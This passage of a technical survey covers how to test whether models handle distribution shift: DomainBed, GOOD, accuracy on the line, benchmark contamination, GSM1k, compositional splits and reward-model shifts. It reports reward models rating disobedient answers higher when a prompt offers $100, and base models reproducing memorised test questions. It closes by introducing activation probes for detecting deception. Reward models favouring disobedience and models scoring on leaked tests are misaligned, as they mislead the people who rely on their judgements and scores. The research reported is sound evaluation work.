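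Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a domain generalization method is incomplete until its developers specify how to choose the final model. They built DomainBed, a testbed of seven image datasets, and compared nine algorithms under three ways of choosing models. Carefully tuned empirical risk minimization (ERM) matched the best published results. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most earlier reported gains to inconsistent testing. It fixes the splits, hyperparameters and model selection for nine methods that combine several kinds of data, such as video and sound.

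Even a suitable validation set can be too small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested ways of correcting models that rely on spurious features. It chose settings by averaging accuracy over groups, such as each combination of label and spurious feature. These validation scores consistently overestimated test performance, and for the more complex spurious features they sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings. This was probably because the rarest groups had very few validation examples. If a group has only ten validation images, one image changes its accuracy by ten percentage points.

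Scores based on ID validation are more relevant to developers who have no shifted data to tune on. A benchmark that reports scores from both ID and OOD validation, as GOOD does, lets readers choose which to use. Reporting only the better score for each method would mix the quality of the method with the quality of the data used to tune it.

### Rankings that depend on the shift

On the HIV task, DIR beats ERM by 9.4 points on the concept split by size but loses by 2.8 points on the covariate split. The 2.8-point difference is about as large as the standard deviation of ERM's scores (2.86), so a single run of each method could easily have reversed their order. Averaging over ten runs reduces the standard error of the difference to about 1 point, which makes the reversal fairly convincing for this split, but it doesn't account for how the scores might change with a different sample of molecules.

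The pattern holds in only some of GOOD's other tasks. The benchmark pairs datasets with domain features, and in ten of these pairs the model classifies or scores whole graphs. DIR did worse than ERM on all ten covariate splits. On the concept splits, it did better on three, all of them molecular (HIV by size, and PCBA by scaffold and by size), and worse on the other seven. Gui and colleagues suggest that DIR weakens spurious correlations by recombining parts of the training graphs, but that this doesn't create anything like the new sizes or scaffolds in a covariate test. Their explanation fits the covariate results, but the seven worse results on concept splits show that recombination often doesn't help there either.

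Counting first places is a weaker way to compare methods. GroupDRO came first on 8 of GOOD's 34 shifted splits and VREx on 7. With eight or nine methods per split, equally good methods would each come first about four times by luck.

Ye and colleagues looked for the same kind of dependence in images, using four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. For each dataset, an algorithm gets +1 if its accuracy is above ERM's by more than ERM's standard error, −1 if it is below by more than that, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the totals for some of the 16 algorithms, and their accuracy on Colored MNIST, one of the correlation-shift datasets:

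| Algorithm | Diversity shift (4 datasets) | Correlation shift (3 datasets) | Accuracy on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | −1 | 28.6% |
| MMD | +2 | −1 | 50.7% |
| SagNet | +1 | −2 | 30.5% |
| ERM | 0 | 0 | 29.9% |
| IRM | −1 | 0 | 60.2% |
| VREx | −1 | +1 | 56.3% |
| GroupDRO | −1 | +1 | 32.5% |
| DANN | −2 | −3 | 24.5% |

No algorithm beat ERM on both groups. Among the other 15 algorithms, the totals on the two groups have a correlation of about −0.1, so one total does not help predict the other.

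The totals ignore the size of each difference. MMD, tied for first under diversity shift, beat ERM by 0.2 to 0.5 points on three datasets but lost by 4.3 on the fourth, so its average accuracy was lower than ERM's. IRM's 30-point gain on Colored MNIST and its 1.8-point loss on CelebA cancel out in its total. VREx and GroupDRO score +1 only because of their results on Colored MNIST, and they were no different from ERM on the other two correlation-shift datasets. Ye and colleagues warn that the totals don't prove one algorithm better than another.

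The two groups of datasets also differ in ways other than the shift. For Colored MNIST and CelebA, Ye and colleagues chose models using data from the test distribution. For three of the four diversity-shift datasets, they used held-out data from the training domains. The GOOD comparison doesn't have this problem, because each pair of splits uses the same dataset and the same types of validation data.

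### Evidence that gains carry over

Jeon and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that a method which helps with one shift tends to help with others. Their study is much larger, with over 100,000 trained models. They mainly used five image datasets that record several attributes of each image. One is dSprites, whose coloured shapes resemble the toy images.

The study created three kinds of shift by choosing which images to train on: spurious correlation, low data drift (rare values) and unseen data shift (missing values). The test set contains every combination of attributes equally often. Applying each kind of shift to each of three attributes gives nine single shifts. The kinds of shift can be combined in four ways, each with six possible assignments of attributes, which gives 24 combined shifts. The 33 cases for each of five datasets make 165 pairs of training and test sets, and three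 real-world datasets add one pair each, for a total of 168.

Spurious correlation was the hardest single shift, followed by unseen values, and rare values were the easiest. Adding another shift to spurious correlation made almost no difference, which may be partly a floor effect. In dSprites, which has three shapes and three colours, a model that relies entirely on colour would get a third of the test images right, the same as guessing, so adding an unseen size couldn't lower its score. Spurious correlation may therefore dominate partly because of how strong Jeon and colleagues made the correlation.

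Jeon and colleagues made the correlation very strong, with only 1% of the training images breaking it. The Shapes3D training set had 65 images, so it probably contained about one counterexample. They also set aside 20% of these images for validation, and the counterexample could have been among them, so a model trained on the rest might have had no evidence about whether the label referred to shape or colour. The dSprites training sets were larger, at about 1,090 images, but still had only about 11 counterexamples.

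### Why the studies may disagree

Much of the disagreement may come from the kinds of methods each study tested. Most of the algorithms that Ye and colleagues tested were designed specifically for robustness, while Jeon and colleagues included standard image augmentations, which train a model on cropped, recoloured or otherwise altered copies of each image. These augmentations had the best overall results, but they also raised accuracy when there was no shift. Suppose an augmentation raises accuracy from 80% to 87% with no shift and from 60% to 67% under each of three shifts. Its gains carry over between shifts, but each shift still lowers accuracy by 20 points. With training sets of a few hundred images, almost anything that makes better use of the data would have this effect.

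Pretraining also changes the rankings. The next table shows the average accuracy of some of the methods on the five controlled datasets, starting from either random weights or weights pretrained on ImageNet. ResNet18 is the ordinary baseline network, and PnD and OccamNets are designed to reduce reliance on spurious features.

| Method | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 62.4% | 81.5% |
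| RandAug (augmentation) | 71.5% | 85.3% |
| PnD | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| OccamNets | 65.0% | 77.6% |
| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% |

PnD scores 5.7 points higher than the baseline when neither is pretrained, and 3.9 points lower when both are. Ye and colleagues used a pretrained network for all four diversity-shift datasets, but for only one of the three correlation-shift datasets. Pretraining could therefore explain some of the difference they found between the two kinds of shift.

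Pretraining can also change what the test measures. As *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out, the usual definition of the task requires an unseen test domain but doesn't address pretrained weights. Even if the training set has no blue objects, blue isn't new to the model if the pretraining images included them.

Averaging can also hide reversals. On the two HIV splits by size, DIR averages 64.9 and ERM 61.6. From these averages alone, a reader would conclude that DIR handles size shifts better. Jeon and colleagues average over attributes and datasets as well as random seeds. They publish detailed results for each kind of shift, but they claim only that gains generally carry over.

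Any comparison of methods under spurious correlation depends on how many counterexamples the training data contains. Every method fails when there are too few, and ERM succeeds on its own when there are enough. Salaudeen and Koyejo show how sensitive results can be to the choice of training data, using versions of Colored MNIST in which the correlation between colour and label is +90%, +80% or −90%. Accuracy on the worst domain stayed far below the median when they added a domain with a correlation of +70%, but the gap mostly closed when they added one with −80%, because the training data then included a domain much like the hardest test domain.

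Finally, the studies use different data. DIR's reversals occurred only with molecules, which have no safe equivalent of cropping or recolouring because a small change to a molecule can change its activity. The type of spurious feature may also matter. Zhou and colleagues argue that methods that use group information do best when the spurious feature is simple and shifts strongly, as colour does in Colored MNIST, and lose their advantage when it is complex and shifts subtly.

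These results can be reconciled. General improvements, such as augmentation and pretraining, probably help with most shifts in images. There is much weaker evidence that specialised methods help with more than one kind of shift. A more direct test would be to run the same algorithms on covariate and concept splits of the same images, with and without pretraining, and subtract each method's no-shift gain.

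### Separating the effects of two shifts

When a test combines two shifts, a designer can measure their separate effects by testing all four combinations. Suppose shift A is a reversed colour correlation, shift B is a change to much smaller shapes, and a model has these scores:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 90% | 75% |
| With A | 80% | 72% |

How much accuracy does the model lose because of A? Adding A to the no-shift condition costs 10 points, but adding it when B is already present costs only 3. The average is 6.5 points. For B, the two figures are 15 and 8, with an average of 11.5. The averages add up to 18 points, the total loss when both shifts occur. (This way of dividing a total is the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory.)

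The averages don't show that the shifts overlap. The separate losses of 10 and 15 points add up to 25, which is 7 more than the combined loss. Perhaps some images are hard enough that either shift alone makes the model fail. If the deployment data also had small shapes, a developer who fixed only the colour problem would gain 3 points, so the average of 6.5 would be too high.

With only the combined condition and a no-shift control, the tester would know that the model lost 18 points, but the loss from A alone could be anywhere from zero to 18 points, or even more. Two methods could also tie at 72% in the combined condition despite handling the individual shifts differently. A second method that scored 90% with no shift, 72% with A and 83% with B would handle colour worse than the first and size better. A developer who expected only one of these shifts would have a clear reason to prefer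 one method, but the combined test would show no difference.

A designer can build the four conditions in two ways. One is to train a single model and give it four test sets, so that differences between conditions can't come from the training data. The other is to train four models on differently selected data and give them all the same test set, so that differences can't come from the difficulty of the test images. Jeon and colleagues chose the second way. Their seven single and combined shifts, plus a control, cover all eight combinations of three shifts.

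The second way works only if the training sets are the same size. In Shapes3D they ranged from 49 to 624 images, so Jeon and colleagues compared the difficulty of shifts mainly on dSprites and CelebA, where they could equalise the sizes.

Overlap between shifts takes more data to measure than a simple drop, because its estimate includes the noise from all four scores. With 1,600 independent test images per condition, the standard error of the 7-point overlap in the example would be about 2 points. With 80 images, the size of the DeepFashion test set in Jeon and colleagues' study, it would be about 9 points. Testing the same images in every condition can reduce the standard error. Accounting for differences between models requires repeated training runs.

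A floor on scores can also make losses overlap. If the lowest plausible score is 70%, two large losses have to overlap, regardless of how the model works. A designer can avoid this by making each shift mild enough that the combined score stays well above guessing.

### Methods tuned to a known test

Once a benchmark is public, developers can learn how its designers built the shift and exploit that knowledge. This happened with VQA-CP, a test of answering questions about images. Its designers sorted the questions in an existing dataset, VQA v2, into 65 types by their first few words. They assigned each combination of question type and answer to either training or test. If "yes" is the usual answer to "Is there a ..." in training, it tends to be rare in the test. A model that has learned to answer from the question's wording alone should therefore fail.

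Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, noticed that the answer frequencies in the test were roughly the inverse of those in training. They wrote a program that looks up the question type and picks a random answer, favouring those that were rare in training. It never sees the image. The table compares its accuracy with that of a standard trained model, and with the same model when it must reject its own first choice:

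| Method | Yes/no, OOD test | Number, OOD test | Other, OOD test | Yes/no, ID data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 79.5% |
| Standard model, first choice rejected | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 44.1% |
| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 55.4% |

Random guessing beat every published method in their comparison on both yes/no and number questions, where the best earlier scores were 72.8% and 31.1%. The same trick works on the toy concept test, where colour agrees with the label in 10% of images. A rule that answers "square" for red and "circle" for green scores 90% without using shape.

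Most published methods didn't invert the answers so openly. But VQA-CP had no official validation set, and most developers tuned their methods on the test set. Tuning on a test with inverted answers favours settings that invert answers, even unintentionally. Teney and colleagues show this with a simple method that discourages the model from answering correctly when given a random image instead of the original. With the setting that did best on the test, overall accuracy rose from 38.8% to 55.4%, higher than any published result in their comparison. Accuracy on the "other" questions, which are hard to guess, rose only from 44.0% to 44.2%.

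Developers often checked that a method still worked on ordinary data by retraining it on VQA v2, which hid the problem because answers there are more balanced and inverting them does less harm. After retraining, Teney and colleagues' method scored only 2.7 points below the standard model. Without retraining, it scored 10.5 points below on 8,000 examples held out from its original training data. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both ID and OOD data, and concentrating on the "other" questions.

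One suggestion for new benchmarks is to include several splits with different types and strengths of shift. In the toy dataset, a designer could use test sets in which colour agrees with the label 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. A model that uses only shape would score about the same on all three, while a model that inverts the colour rule would score 90%, 50% and 10%. Keeping the direction of the shift secret would help too, but only until developers had submitted enough models to work it out from their scores.

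### When better ID accuracy always means better OOD accuracy

A benchmark can also mislead if it does not penalise the weakness it is meant to test. On many OOD benchmarks, OOD accuracy rises almost linearly with ID accuracy across models. Researchers call this *accuracy on the line* and often take it as evidence that spurious correlations do little harm in practice, and that the best way to improve OOD accuracy is to improve ID accuracy.

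Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, draw a different conclusion. A model that exploits a spurious correlation gains accuracy on ID data and should lose that gain when the correlation breaks. If the models with the highest ID accuracy still do best on the OOD test, the test probably doesn't break a correlation that matters. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift can reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that ID and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive relationship when these conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined had such a relationship, so they call those benchmarks *misspecified* for detecting this reliance.

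Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with an example from chest X-rays. In one dataset, many images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will do well at any hospital where most X-rays come from patients already in treatment. Testing it at several such hospitals would produce accuracy on the line without revealing that the model misses collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

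The choice of models to compare also affects whether a benchmark shows accuracy on the line. For example, toy models might follow colour on a randomly chosen share of the images and try to use shape on the rest. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of the ID images and 10% of the OOD images.

| Follows colour on | Accuracy when using shape | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of images | 80% | 82% | 66% |
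| 20% of images | 90% | 90% | 74% |
| 20% of images | 100% | 98% | 82% |
| 0% of images | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% of images | 80% | 85% | 45% |

The first three models rely on colour equally and differ only in how well they recognise shapes. Their OOD accuracy rises with their ID accuracy along a perfect line, although each loses 16 points because of colour. The first model and the other two recognise shapes equally well, but the more they follow colour, the higher their ID accuracy and the lower their OOD accuracy. Someone who tested only the first three models might wrongly conclude that the split contains no harmful correlation. Including some models designed to ignore colour would make this mistake less likely.

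Pooling different test items can have a similar effect. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used OOD test sets for groups of items on which models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. They found such groups, sometimes making up more than half of the test set, and report that the items in them have something recognisable in common.

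For example, suppose 20% of the test images break a spurious correlation and the rest are in-distribution. One model scores 80% on the in-distribution images and 50% on the others, for an overall accuracy of 74%. Another scores 92% and 30%, for an overall accuracy of 79.6%. The second model looks better overall, although it is much worse on the images that break the correlation.

This finding complicates the claim that benchmarks with accuracy on the line are misspecified. Some of these benchmarks do contain harmful shifts, and a tester could use the relevant items instead of discarding the whole benchmark. But searching for items on which better models do worse will also pick up wrong labels and some chance patterns. The groups of items found this way are more convincing if the pattern also appears in models that were not used in the search, and if someone has checked the labels.

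In the tabular datasets that Liu and colleagues studied, a straight line predicted OOD accuracy from in-distribution accuracy well for some shifts and hardly at all for others, which is evidence against a general rule in either direction. Accuracy on the line is also no reason to reject a benchmark meant for a different purpose. For example, a test on new colours can measure whether a model copes with them even if the models that do best on familiar colours also do best on new ones.

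Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues advise researchers who study spurious correlations to choose benchmarks without accuracy on the line, and not to average results across benchmarks. A later version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* lists the few datasets that qualify and suggests building more from events that disrupt familiar correlations, such as a pandemic. Selecting benchmarks this way is sensible for comparing which methods work best when a correlation breaks, but, like choosing splits for their large performance gaps, it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

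## Isolating shifts when testing language models

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text using a vast collection of writing, much of it from the web. In *fine-tuning*, developers adapt the model on far fewer examples. A tester who controls the fine-tuning data can hold out a topic or a level of difficulty, much as a designer of image tests can hold out a colour. But, as with pretrained image models, the model may already have seen such material in pretraining, and few developers disclose what their pretraining data contain.

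### Test questions in the pretraining data

Some large collections of training text are public, so researchers can search them for test questions. Based on one such collection, *Infini-gram mini* (2025) classifies 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, as contaminated, along with 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

When a model's training data are secret, its output can reveal some of them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four *base models*, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the reference answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the coding problems in HumanEval and 80% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base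 reproduced 9% and under 1%, respectively.

To correct the scores, the study counts every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last of the four models. This correction is too harsh to estimate what the model would score without the leak. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, but it could score at most 19.9% because it had reproduced all the other questions. It answered about 86% of the questions it hadn't reproduced correctly, compared with 92% of those it had. Even the 86% may be inflated, because a model can have seen a question without reproducing it.

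Besides exact copies, training data can contain *semantic duplicates*, examples that pose a test problem in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for them in all of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, a model with public training data. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of their CodeForces problems, which come from programming contests. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they had confirmed.

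They then fine-tuned Olmo on duplicates of half the puzzles in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves but stayed flat on a related set of detective puzzles, so Spiesberger and colleagues call the effect *shallow generalisation*. It is less certain that the generalisation is shallow, because the detective puzzles may have been too hard to show an improvement. Olmo scored only 28% on them, and guessing gives about 24%.

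### Three ways to define the shift

A tester who can't inspect the pretraining data has three main options:

- Train a model from scratch on data the tester controls. The training distribution is then known exactly, but the model is likely to be small, and the result may not carry over to large pretrained models.
- Fine-tune a pretrained model and define the shift relative to the fine-tuning data alone. This measures how far the effects of fine-tuning spread, but not whether the model can handle something it has never seen.
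- Write new test items that match those of a public test. If the match is good, the new items differ from the old ones only in being new, and any drop in accuracy measures the advantage of familiarity.

The third option is a no-shift test, like ImageNet-V2, and it can fail in the same way if the new items are harder.

### GSM1k and its successors

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems written to match GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500. The researchers used no language models to write the new problems and kept them private.

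The GSM1k team asked annotators to write problems with a given number of steps, in the same proportions as in GSM8K, and showed them three GSM8K problems of about that length. A second annotator solved each problem, and the team discarded it if the second answer differed from the first. Finally, the team dropped problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with larger numbers.

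Several checks suggest that the new problems matched the old ones well. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 annotators solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. Two models that predate GSM8K's release did about equally well on both sets.

The timed check is weak evidence because the annotators' scores varied so much that it could easily have missed a 10% difference in difficulty. Discarding problems with conflicting answers removed about a third of the first drafts, which were probably harder or more ambiguous than the rest. This may be why GSM1k seems slightly easier than GSM8K. If GSM1k is easier, comparing the two would slightly understate the advantage of familiarity with GSM8K.

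The worst models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and nearly all the Phi and Mistral models dropped somewhat. The strongest models of the time dropped very little. Models that gave the GSM8K text a higher probability tended to drop more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, so memorised questions probably don't fully explain the drops. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training data similar to GSM8K, or chose between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores.

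A matched set can miss shallow generalisation. A model trained on rewritten GSM8K problems would probably improve on GSM1k too, because the problems are of the same kind. Equal scores on the two sets are evidence that a model isn't recalling particular questions, but they don't show that it can do other kinds of arithmetic.

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, set stricter conditions for a matched set. It has to pass four tests:

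- Models from before the public benchmark's release do equally well on both sets.
- The questions in the two sets are about equally similar in meaning.
- A classifier can't tell the two sets apart.
- People can't tell them apart either.

They made such a set for one category of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Some of the 20 models scored up to 16 points lower on the new questions, and GPT-4 scored 11 points lower. But passing the tests only means that nobody detected a difference. For two of the three older models, the comparison of difficulty had a margin of 7 to 8 points, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

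A more recent example tests programming agents. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 tasks that its developers wrote from scratch, which limits contamination. In 2026, Lo and Lo made a new test, MaxxBench, by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a rerun of the comparison in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%.

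The drops could mean that the models had adapted to the original tasks, or that the changes made the tasks harder. Harder tasks would lower every model's accuracy, and these two models did lose similar amounts. The rerun has no equivalent of GSM1k's human solving times, so timing programmers on both versions would help to separate the two explanations.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

Other tests, such as COGS, ask whether a model can combine familiar parts in new ways. To isolate this ability, a designer has to keep the parts equally common in training and test while changing how they combine. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, turned this idea into a formula. They call the parts *atoms* and the combinations *compounds*. If item k makes up a share p_k of the training data and q_k of the test data, the similarity of the two distributions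 is

C_α = Σ_k p_k^α · q_k^(1−α)

and the divergence is 1 − C_α. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For atoms, Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5, which treats training and test alike. For compounds they set it to 0.1, so that the divergence depends mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all.

The following example has two verbs and two forms of question:

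| Question | Training set A | Training set B | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed ...? | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Who produced ...? | 5% | 0% | 45% |
| Did ... direct ...? | 5% | 0% | 45% |
| Did ... produce ...? | 45% | 50% | 5% |

Each verb and each form of question makes up half of every column, so the atom divergence is 0 for both training sets. The compound divergence for training set A is

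1 − 2 × (0.45^0.1 × 0.05^0.9 + 0.05^0.1 × 0.45^0.9) ≈ 0.15

and for training set B it is

1 − 2 × (0.5^0.1 × 0.05^0.9) ≈ 0.87

Removing the rare combinations from training accounts for most of the difference. Set A has the same proportions as the correlated training set of coloured shapes, but with verbs instead of colours.

Set B may also be unsolvable. If "who" always comes with "directed", a learner can't tell which word is responsible for which part of the answer. A larger dataset can avoid this by using each atom in many different compounds.

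Keysers and colleagues applied the method to Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), a set of 239,357 questions that a model must translate into database queries. They generated the questions from 443 rules and recorded which rules produced each one, so they could count atoms and compounds exactly. They then used an algorithm to build the training and test sets one question at a time, to get a high compound divergence (about 0.7) while keeping the atom divergence at or below 0.02.

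Three neural networks trained on about 96,000 questions scored 97% to 99% on a random split and 15% to 19% on splits with high compound divergence. Tuning the networks on a random split prevented the settings from favouring the particular combinations in the test. Over a range of splits, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, and the difference in length for 11% to 22%.

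The high-divergence splits still don't completely isolate one kind of shift. Their training queries are 16% to 27% shorter on average than their test queries, and when the networks made mistakes, their answers were about 20% too short. Length may therefore have caused some of the errors. Matching the lengths as well would show whether it did, but would require discarding data.

Later work extends the method to data that wasn't generated from rules. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) requires only that every atom occur at least once in training, so an atom can be rare in the training set and common in the test set. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) applies the original approach to videos, with verbs and nouns as the atoms.

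With a pretrained model, a tester can compute these divergences only for the fine-tuning data. A combination missing from that data may occur thousands of times in the pretraining data, and the model would then be recalling it instead of composing it.

### Three kinds of novelty in mathematics

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, defined their shifts relative to fine-tuning. They wrote 40 programs that generate mathematics problems, each built around one solution strategy and with an adjustable level of complexity. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time and tested it on three kinds of new problem:

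| Kind | Training problems | Test problems | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Levels 1 and 2 of a problem type | Higher levels of the same type | +53 points for logic puzzles, +8 for geometry |
| Compositional | Two skills, separately | Problems that need both skills | Little or none in most cases |
| Transformative | Problems that a standard method solves | Similar problems where that method fails | Mostly none, and −30 for matrix rank |

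Accuracy on new problems like those in training rose by 61 points for the logic puzzles and 31 for geometry. The gains from training therefore carried over almost completely to harder logic puzzles, but much less to harder geometry problems.

The compositional result is harder to interpret because the model hadn't always learned the separate skills. Its accuracy on pattern-matching problems rose only from 6% to 22%. If a new problem required that skill and another on which the model was 80% accurate, and its errors on the two were independent, it would solve only about 18% of such problems even if it had no difficulty combining the skills. The product of the two accuracies is therefore a fairer target than 100%.

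The transformative problems change more than the strategy. One training problem asks for the roots of the cubic −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240, which a solver can find by trying fractions. The matching test problem is

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

The test equation x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0 has no rational root, so trying fractions fails. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns the left side into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ − 4, and multiplying by t⁵ gives a quadratic equation in t⁵. The test equation needs a new idea, but it also has a higher degree and takes more algebra than the training equations. A tester could separate these difficulties by giving the model the substitution as a hint. If the model still failed, the missing idea wouldn't be the only obstacle.

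Some of the test problems may not have been new to the model either. Before any reinforcement learning, it solved 70% of the transformative matrix problems, and training on the standard method lowered this to about 40%. This is good evidence about the effect of the extra training, but much weaker evidence about whether the model could invent a strategy, since it apparently had one already.

Sun and colleagues also tested four stronger models without further training, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. Their accuracy was close to 100% on the simplest problems and fell towards zero on the most complex. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones. The three-way design is still useful because a developer can generate new problems and repeat the test on any model.

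### Training from scratch to test reasoning

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) trains language models from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy to study *chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. It varies the task, length and format of the problems separately, and concludes that this reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

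For example, suppose a model learns to replace every letter of a four-letter word with the next letter of the alphabet. A new task might be to do this and then reverse the word. A new length would be a six-letter word, and a new format would be the same request in different wording. Only the new task needs an operation that may be missing from the training data, so the tester has to check that those data are enough to determine the right answer.

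Training from scratch rules out help from undisclosed data, which makes the cause of a failure much clearer. The conclusion about language models in general is weak because a large pretrained model has seen many tasks, lengths and formats, so a change that is a severe shift for a model in DataAlchemy may be no shift for the larger one. The experiment supports the claim that chain-of-thought reasoning depends on the training distribution, but it can't show how far outside its training distribution any particular commercial model can go.

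### New prompts and new responses

Developers often fine-tune a language model using a *reward model*, which scores the language model's answers. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people or another model marked one as better. As fine-tuning changes the language model, its answers may become unlike any in the reward model's training data.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested two kinds of shift. For a *prompt shift*, they trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles, with preferences from the same group of annotators. For a *response shift*, they kept the prompts the same and had a different language model write the responses.

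The response shift is better isolated than the prompt shift because the prompts stay the same. Changing the prompts also changes the responses, since a summary of a news article differs from a summary of a Reddit post. GPT-4 labelled the new responses by the same procedure that produced the original labels, which reduces the risk that the standard of judgement also changed.

Lin and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model with the one implied by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO trains the language model directly on the preferences, and the implied reward for an answer increases with how much training raised that answer's probability. The implied reward model did worse under both shifts.

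In a larger experiment that mixed the shifts, the ordinary model outperformed the DPO version in 52% of comparisons on familiar data but in over 90% on new data, where the average gap was 3 points and the largest was 7. It covered three language models and six datasets, so it gives a better idea of how often the ordinary model wins. The controlled experiment used a single small model, but it shows that either shift alone is enough to make the DPO version perform worse than the ordinary model.

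### Why a large shift can be an easy test

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 shifts for reward models. In each one, a model learns from one dataset to pick the response that better follows an instruction, and then has to do the same on another dataset. The shifts are of two types. *Extreme* shifts make a drastic change, such as from programming to US history or from easy puzzles to hard ones. *Probing* shifts target a particular wrong rule that the model may have learned. Two examples are:

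- In training, the better response is always the shorter one. In the test, it is always the longer one.
- The test prompts offer the responder a reward, such as $100, for disobeying the instruction.

The language model LLaMA-30B judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy after being trained to judge programming answers. Clymer and colleagues estimated the best achievable score at about 97% by training on the target data. But models that did well on extreme shifts often failed on probing ones. For example, many scored the disobedient response higher when the prompt offered $100 for it.

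*Perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, is part of the explanation. Good answers tend to be more predictable than bad ones, so a rule that always picks the response with lower perplexity does fairly well without any fine-tuning. Across the 69 shifts, this rule's accuracy correlated with the fine-tuned model's at 0.7. The fine-tuned model matched the rule's choice on 70% of the test examples but made the right choice on only 66%.

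This doesn't prove that the model had learned to use perplexity. If it had, it should have copied the rule's mistakes most closely after training on data where the rule worked well, but that relationship was weak, with a correlation of 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning brings out features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable tone, and that these features also make a response predictable. They describe their evidence for this as weak.

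Whichever explanation is right, the results show why a test on very different data can be easy. Suppose the correct answer is the more predictable one in 85% of the history questions. A model that always picks the more predictable answer will score 85%, about as well as a model that tries to follow instructions but makes some mistakes. If a tester then keeps the subject the same but selects only questions where the correct answer is the less predictable one, the first model will score 0%, while a model that follows instructions perfectly will still score 100%.

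A test can show which of two rules a model follows only on items where the rules give different answers. A small, targeted change can make them disagree on every item, while a change of subject may alter almost everything about the items and still leave the rules in agreement on most of them. When a tester can't build a targeted set, it helps to report the simpler rule's accuracy on the large shift. Clymer and colleagues subtract that accuracy from the model's and divide the difference by the best achievable accuracy.

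Targeted tests need controls too. A model that fails when the prompt offers $100 may be responding to the money, or it may have trouble with any instruction not to do something. Running the same prompts without the offer would distinguish these two explanations.

Clymer and colleagues also chose 15 difficult shifts as a benchmark and used it to compare ways of adapting the model. On their measure, ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA gained 4%, and *mass mean shift*, which works with the model's internal activations, gained 12%. But they chose these shifts partly because ordinary fine-tuning did badly on them, so the benchmark puts it at a disadvantage. The gap was smaller across the full sets of shifts. Both methods gained 7% on the extreme shifts, while on the probing shifts mass mean shift gained 14% and fine-tuning gained 9%.

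### Detecting deception from activations

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A probe for deception learns from examples of honest and deceptive answers. It will use anything that separates the two groups, such as length if most of the deceptive answers are longer, much as an image model can use colour instead of shape.

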